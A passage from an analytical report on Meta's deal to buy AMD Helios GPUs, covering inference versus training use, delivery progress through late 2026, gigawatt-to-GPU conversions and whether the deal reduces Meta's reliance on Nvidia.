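Meta's own chips make it even harder to forecast how it will use AMD's. If the MTIA 450 and 500 work as well as Meta hopes, they should take over much of the generative AI inference from 2027, leaving AMD's more flexible GPUs free for training or for models that change often. But the MTIA 300 is built to train ranking and recommendation models, which the MI350X does now. MTIA therefore competes with AMD in both inference and training, so the use of AMD's GPUs in 2028 may depend more on how well MTIA works than on what Zuckerberg intended in February 2026.

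A late or disappointing MTIA 450 would push AMD's GPUs toward language-model inference, but they could just as well move away from it. Because the GPUs are programmable, Meta can put off the decision. This flexibility has a drawback, though, if the custom chip really has only 144 GB of memory.

### Inference inside training

There is a further difficulty, which is that training a modern model involves a great deal of inference.

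Developers usually begin by pretraining a model to predict the next token in existing text. Later, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at solving a problem, such as a programming task. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

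Generating those attempts is ordinary decode, the same calculation as answering a user, and it can take most of the GPU time. The illustrative GPU from earlier generates about 3,530 tokens a second with its 50-billion-weight model. Training on a token takes about six operations per weight, compared with two for generating it. If the GPU reaches 40% of its top arithmetic speed during training, it trains on about 13,300 tokens a second. Generating the attempts then takes 79% of the GPU time but only a quarter of the arithmetic.

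The real share varies widely. It rises if the developer discards many attempts without learning from them, and falls if a small model drafts tokens for the large one. Pretraining involves hardly any decode, so inference's share of all the computing used to train a model depends on how the developer divides that computing between the two stages. Developers also run inference to create artificial training text and to test unfinished models.

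A developer can run the two parts of reinforcement learning on different GPUs. One group generates attempts at tasks, and the other uses them to update the model's weights and sends back the new version. The GPUs generating attempts don't have to stay synchronized with one another, so they need less networking than those updating the weights. Meta could in principle generate attempts on AMD's GPUs and update the weights on Nvidia's. It would have to manage small differences in how the two companies' chips round numbers, because the training software is designed for attempts that come from exactly the model it is adjusting, and a mismatch can make learning unstable.

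A GPU in the writing group could run inference all day without serving a member of the public. Zuckerberg's phrase "efficient inference compute" and AMD's statement that Meta uses Instinct GPUs for training would both describe it correctly. Neither company has said that Meta divides its work this way. But because it might, an investor who knows only that the GPUs run inference can't tell whether their output goes to users or is used to train a better model, and so can't judge whether AMD's business depends on the popularity of Meta's products.

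### What would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the share of AMD GPU hours that Meta spends serving users, counted over a full week to include any training done at night. Language models and ranking models should be counted separately. The remaining hours should be reported in two categories, updating weights and generating training data.

Meta would have to publish the same figure for its Nvidia GPUs. If serving users took 80% of the AMD GPUs' hours and 40% of the Nvidia GPUs' hours, Meta would be treating AMD as its inference supplier. If it took 65% of both, Meta would be using AMD mostly for inference, but no more than it uses Nvidia. Meta would also have to give the figure for the custom MI450 separately, since hundreds of thousands of older GPUs could otherwise obscure how it uses the new ones.

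Meta has commercial reasons to keep such numbers private, but less sensitive facts would help. AMD could publish the custom chip's memory size and speed, which would confirm or refute the report of 144 GB. Meta could name any leading language model it has trained or currently serves on AMD hardware.

The location of the racks would also help show whether they are for inference. In February Su said that AMD and Meta were already planning which data centers the GPUs would go into. If Meta put most of the first gigawatt at one site and linked the racks with a very fast network, it would be paying for a setup that large-scale training needs and serving users mostly does not. If it spread the racks over many sites with ordinary links between them, inference would be the more likely purpose.

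## Whether Meta now depends less on Nvidia

AMD's GPUs can replace Nvidia's only after Meta has received them and got them working. The 6-gigawatt figure covers capacity at four stages, and almost all of it is still at the first two.

| Stage | Capacity under the February deal, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Announced | Up to 6 gigawatts over five years |
| Committed | 1 gigawatt |
| Delivered | The first Helios racks, number undisclosed |
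| Working | Some racks online and under test |

Meta also uses hundreds of megawatts of older AMD GPUs in production every day, so it had an alternative to Nvidia before the February deal. The deal has so far added little to that alternative.

### Delivery up to December 2026

AMD's schedule was in doubt before the deal was announced. On 23 February, the day before the announcement, The Next Platform (2026) discussed a SemiAnalysis forecast that AMD would make samples and small numbers of Helios systems in the second half of 2026, but would not reach mass production until the second quarter of 2027. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, blamed the delay on trouble with TSMC's new 2-nanometer manufacturing process, according to Wccftech's *The race for the best AI infrastructure heats up*.

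Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays* quotes Anush Elangovan, who leads AMD's software development, as replying that the assessment was wrong and that AMD was "on target for 2H 2026". The two sides were partly discussing different milestones, because AMD could ship its first racks in 2026 and still not mass-produce them until 2027. The Next Platform found the forecast puzzling, since AMD had not mentioned a delay in its results a few weeks earlier and would have been expected to disclose one that large.

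In *AMD and Meta's Deal is One of the Most Significant AI Infrastructure*, an analysis for the research firm GlobalData, Valle (2026) also asked whether the partnership would succeed, but still expected it to give Meta more bargaining power and fewer supply bottlenecks.

According to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026), Su announced on 23 July that Helios was "in full production" and that shipments would begin at the end of the third quarter. Two days later, the SemiAnalysis report *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) described production as slow and difficult. Each Helios tray has many loose cables between its parts, which makes it hard to assemble. Nvidia had similar trouble with an earlier generation of racks and removed the cables from Vera Rubin. Signals between AMD's GPUs also weaken so much that up to 85% of the links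 need a retimer, a chip that cleans up a signal and sends it on. Each rack needs more than 550 retimers, which technicians have to tune when they start the rack up.

Meta had early access to Helios by then, and engineers from both companies were testing its hardware and software, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *從EPYC到Helios，AMD與Meta攜手擴展AI的未來* (2026). On 27 October AMD announced that Meta had installed its first Helios systems and was still testing them. AMD gave no date for the wider deployment and no number of systems, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Says Meta Is Testing Helios Systems* (2026). Dina reports that AMD also said Meta "will deploy" the custom GPU. The racks at Meta in October may therefore have held standard GPUs or early samples rather than the chip Meta ordered for its first gigawatt.

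AMD was more upbeat on its third-quarter earnings call a week later. Su said AMD had begun shipping the MI455X "in volume" and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had quickly brought their first racks online, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). Customers were running their latest models on the racks. If that includes work for real users, AMD has beaten SemiAnalysis' February forecast. But Su also said production of Helios and the MI450 series was still at an early stage, according to 东方财富网's translation of the call.

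The latest news is about buyers other than Meta. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Supermicro, a server maker, began shipping Helios systems in early November. Peddie adds that AMD doesn't publish GPU unit sales and reports GPU and server CPU revenue together.

AMD's fourth-quarter revenue forecast of about $17 billion allows a rough estimate of how much it can deliver. If its other businesses stay at their third-quarter level of just under $5 billion, data centers would bring in about $12 billion. AMD expected AI products to bring in more than server CPUs for the first time, which suggests that AI would make up a little over half of that, or about $6 billion. At $20 billion per gigawatt, that buys about 0.3 gigawatts across all of AMD's customers. If Meta gets a fifth, it would receive about 60 megawatts in the quarter, or 6% of what it has committed to buy.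 AI revenue could turn out higher, but some of it will come from older GPUs.

Deliveries should be much larger in 2027. An analyst on the November call put AMD's planned deployments for that year at roughly 3 gigawatts, and Su did not dispute the figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could use all of it, because each is due to be taking its first gigawatt. Microsoft and Oracle also want racks, though Shan and colleagues believe most of Microsoft's will serve OpenAI. So Meta is unlikely to get much more than one gigawatt from AMD by the end of 2027. One gigawatt would be about 7% of the 14 gigawatts of total computing capacity that Meta is reportedly targeting for that year.

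### How many GPUs a gigawatt holds

Comparing Meta's two February orders requires converting gigawatts into processors, and the result depends mainly on how much power a rack draws. A reasonable assumption for a standard Helios rack is 250 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other overhead. One gigawatt would then power 4,000 racks, or 288,000 GPUs. The costs below use the price Mujtaba reported, $5 million to $5.5 million per rack.

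| Power per rack, with overhead | Racks per gigawatt | GPUs per gigawatt | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kilowatts | 5,000 | 360,000 | $25–27.5 billion |
| 250 kilowatts | 4,000 | 288,000 | $20–22 billion |
| 300 kilowatts | about 3,300 | 240,000 | $17–18 billion |

All three rows fit Su's "double-digit billions" per gigawatt, so her phrase cannot show which is right. The rows are evidence against the lower press estimate of about $10 billion per gigawatt, unless Meta gets a very large discount.

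At 250 kilowatts per rack, each GPU accounts for about 3.5 kilowatts, compared with the 1 kilowatt used earlier for a chip alone. The larger figure includes CPUs, networking and cooling, and allows for a much bigger GPU. At 3.5 kilowatts per GPU, giving a billion people an agent that writes a million tokens a day would take about 11 gigawatts rather than 3.3.

Shan and colleagues report that most of Meta's order is for a custom, half-size version of the MI455X, with four compute chiplets instead of eight and six stacks of memory instead of 12. The stacks are also shorter, which explains why the memory falls by two-thirds rather than half, to the 144 GB reported in July. If a half-size GPU draws half the power, a gigawatt could power up to 576,000 of them, but they would do only about as much arithmetic as 288,000 full-size ones.

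If "millions" of Nvidia processors means two million, and a third of them are CPUs, Meta would get about 1.3 million Nvidia GPUs. The committed gigawatt from AMD, counted in full-size GPUs, would be about a fifth of that number, and all six gigawatts would be 1.7 million, more than the Nvidia total. If "millions" means five million, with the same share of CPUs, Meta would get about 3.3 million Nvidia GPUs, and the full AMD order would be about half as large.

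The chips also differ in how much work they do. A full-size MI455X can perform 20 quadrillion eight-bit operations a second, slightly more than the 17.5 quadrillion of Nvidia's Rubin. Half an MI455X would have a little over half of Rubin's arithmetic capacity and exactly half its memory. Counting GPUs would therefore make Meta's AMD order look bigger than it is. On almost any reading, Meta's committed purchases from AMD are much smaller than the Nvidia agreement, though the full 6 gigawatts could be larger.

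### Measures of reliance

The figure that reporters quote most often is Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue, about 9% according to Bloomberg in February. This measures how much Nvidia relies on Meta, not how much Meta relies on Nvidia, and it can fall even when Meta buys more. Nvidia's annual revenue was then about $200 billion, so Meta was spending roughly $18 billion a year with it. If Meta raised that to $27 billion while Nvidia's revenue doubled, Meta's share would fall to less than 7%.

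Meta's capital spending was $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the company expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion over the year, according to 孙. At that level, the first AMD gigawatt would cost about 15% of one year's budget, and Meta will probably pay for most of it in 2027. But the budget also covers land, buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers, and Meta doesn't report how much goes to each chip supplier. Dividing $18 billion by Meta's budget would also mix different years and leave out any Nvidia chips that Meta rents from cloud companies.

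The best measure would be each supplier's share of Meta's installed computing capacity, which Meta doesn't publish either. An invented starting point can still show how the known orders are likely to change Nvidia's share. Suppose Meta ends 2026 with 7 gigawatts, of which Nvidia supplied 5, and reaches 14 gigawatts a year later. Meta's known plans for other AI chips come to about 2.4 gigawatts, made up of 1 gigawatt from AMD, slightly more than 1 gigawatt of its own MTIA chips, and the 375 megawatts of Google's chips that it was close to leasing in December. If Nvidia supplies the other 4.6 gigawatts, its share falls from 71% to 69%.

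In this example, Meta has added three sources of AI chips in a year and still runs almost twice as much Nvidia hardware as before. The real numbers will differ, partly because some of Meta's capacity is ordinary servers. But 孙 reports that Meta planned to nearly double its total capacity in 2026 and was building four clusters of more than a gigawatt each. At that pace, a one-gigawatt order can only slow the growth of Meta's Nvidia fleet.

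### Which of Nvidia's jobs AMD can take over

A small share would matter less if Meta could move any job to AMD's chips when it had to. The half-size GPU makes this harder. Shan and colleagues say that the teams responsible for Meta's recommendation systems chose the design before Meta set up TBD Lab, which develops its leading language models. They also say that TBD Lab now has "no interest in this system" and would much rather have Nvidia's Rubin.

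The reported design explains why. A large language model runs across many GPUs, so a rack's total memory, computing power and networking matter more than a single chip's. The standard Helios rack connects its GPUs with 12 network switches, while Meta's version has six, each with half the capacity. Meta's rack may suit ranking models well, and it gives each GPU a larger share of CPU power, which recommendation systems need. According to the same report, Nvidia made a variant of its GB200 rack for Meta with a similar balance, so the custom AMD rack probably competes most directly with that variant.

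If this is right, the first gigawatt of AMD chips will reduce Meta's reliance on Nvidia for choosing posts and advertisements, but hardly at all for building and running the models behind Muse. For that work, the Google chips that Meta rents are a more useful alternative than AMD's.

This account is uncertain because it comes from one research firm, which does not name its sources at Meta, and it fits poorly with Meta's July plan to deploy the MI450 "across the board". Shan and colleagues also think the standard MI455X will be competitive with Rubin, and report that Zuckerberg has begun exploring changes to Meta's infrastructure strategy. Meta could still take full-size chips for the later gigawatts. In November AMD added a middle option, the MI450X. Peddie says it matches the MI455X's arithmetic and memory speed but has 288 GB of memory, the same amount as Rubin.

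### What AMD and Nvidia have in common

The AMD deal protects Meta best against problems that affect only Nvidia, such as the delay to its Rubin chips. In 2025 Nvidia raised the speed it wanted from Rubin's high-bandwidth memory to catch up with AMD's design. The memory makers struggled to meet the new target, which delayed Rubin until they solved the problem, according to Shan and colleagues. AMD has more memory stacks on each GPU and can run them more slowly, so it could use parts that Nvidia would reject. A customer with both kinds of chip would have had some protection from the delay, but AMD's Helios was not shipping yet.

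AMD and Nvidia both depend on TSMC, but they use partly different production lines. AMD's compute chiplets use TSMC's 2-nanometer process, while Nvidia's Rubin uses the older 3-nanometer one. Meta can therefore get chips from AMD that Nvidia could not have made. But AMD's Venice CPUs also use the 2-nanometer process, so Meta's large CPU order draws on the same supply as its GPU order.

After making the pieces of a GPU, TSMC has to join them to the memory in one package. AMD's MI455X is the largest package of its type that TSMC ships, so each one takes up a lot of packaging capacity. An earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its advanced chips, would cut off the supply of chips from AMD, Nvidia and Google, as well as Meta's own.

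Memory supply also limits both AMD and Nvidia. Their new GPUs were the only ones shipping with HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, in 2026, so the two companies compete directly for it. Shan and colleagues think tight supply also made AMD drop a second, slower kind of memory it had planned to attach to each GPU. Meta's half-size chip uses less high-bandwidth memory for its computing power, with about 14 GB for each quadrillion operations per second, compared with about 16 GB for Rubin and 22 GB for the standard MI455X. In a memory shortage, AMD could therefore supply more computing power to Meta than to a customer that wanted full-size chips.

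Buying from AMD also makes Meta depend on Broadcom in a way that buying from Nvidia doesn't. Nvidia designs the switches that connect the GPUs in its racks, but AMD has to buy them, and only Broadcom sells one fast enough for the standard Helios rack. Broadcom will also supply the retimers for Meta's version. Because Broadcom helps design MTIA and Google's chips too, a serious problem there could delay all three of Meta's main alternatives to Nvidia at once.

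Every supplier's racks need electricity, cooling and a building. When an analyst asked in November whether customers would have the money and land for 3 gigawatts of AMD equipment, Su replied that AMD knew which data centers the GPUs would go to. That is a good sign for AMD's planning, but it doesn't give Meta more sites. An AMD rack adds to Meta's capacity if Meta is short of chips. If the shortage is of power instead, the rack takes the place of an Nvidia one, so Meta depends less on Nvidia but can't do more computing.

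### What a small supplier can do

AMD can be useful to Meta even if it supplies only a small part of Meta's fleet. When Meta negotiates a new order with Nvidia, its bargaining power depends much more on whether it could place that order elsewhere than on which chips it already owns. If AMD could take the next two gigawatts at short notice, Nvidia would have to consider AMD's price, even if AMD had supplied only 7% of Meta's capacity until then. One working gigawatt of AMD GPUs could also keep Meta's most valuable services growing through a six-month delay at Nvidia.

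Morgan (2026) writes in *The Rackscale AI System Roadmaps That AMD Is Using To Chase Money* that large buyers want an alternative both to "keep the heat on" Nvidia and to reduce their supply chain risks. Morgan thinks they want one badly enough to help AMD with its software. That would explain why Meta put so much engineering work into a supplier that provides a small part of its hardware.

The argument is sound, but it requires AMD to have chips to spare and Meta to have work that can run on them. In late 2026 AMD had no chips to spare, because demand for its products exceeded supply. Nvidia could assume that if Meta turned down an offer, AMD could not quickly supply the chips instead. Meta can run ranking and recommendation on AMD's GPUs, and has done so at large scale. But it may not be able to run its leading language models on the chips it ordered from AMD, if most of them really are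 half-size.

Meta's threat to leave carries more weight with AMD than with Nvidia. The first gigawatt of chips is probably worth more than AMD's third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion. So the deal may get Meta better treatment from AMD well before it gets a lower price from Nvidia.

It would be hard to tell whether Nvidia had lowered its prices for Meta, because both companies keep their terms private and Nvidia's profit margin could fall for many other reasons, such as more expensive memory. A new agreement that gave Meta better prices or earlier deliveries than other large customers get would be a useful sign, especially if it followed a successful AMD deployment. Nvidia bought Meta shares in October, possibly to keep a customer that has other options, but it also invests in customers that have few alternatives.

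It would be easier to tell whether AMD can cover a delay in Nvidia's deliveries if Meta named a service that it moved from Nvidia's GPUs to AMD's during a shortage, and said how long the move took and how much slower or more expensive the service became. Meta could count on repeating a move that took a few weeks, but a shortage might end before a year-long move was finished.

AMD's accounts will also provide some evidence, because AMD tells its shareholders when parts of Meta's warrant vest. Outsiders should therefore learn roughly when Meta has received the first gigawatt. An order for the second gigawatt would be stronger evidence. But Meta might place that order to get the rebate in AMD shares even if the chips were only adequate, so the type of GPU would matter as much as the order. If Meta chose full-size chips for TBD Lab, it would be trusting AMD with work that now mostly requires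 chips from Nvidia or Google.
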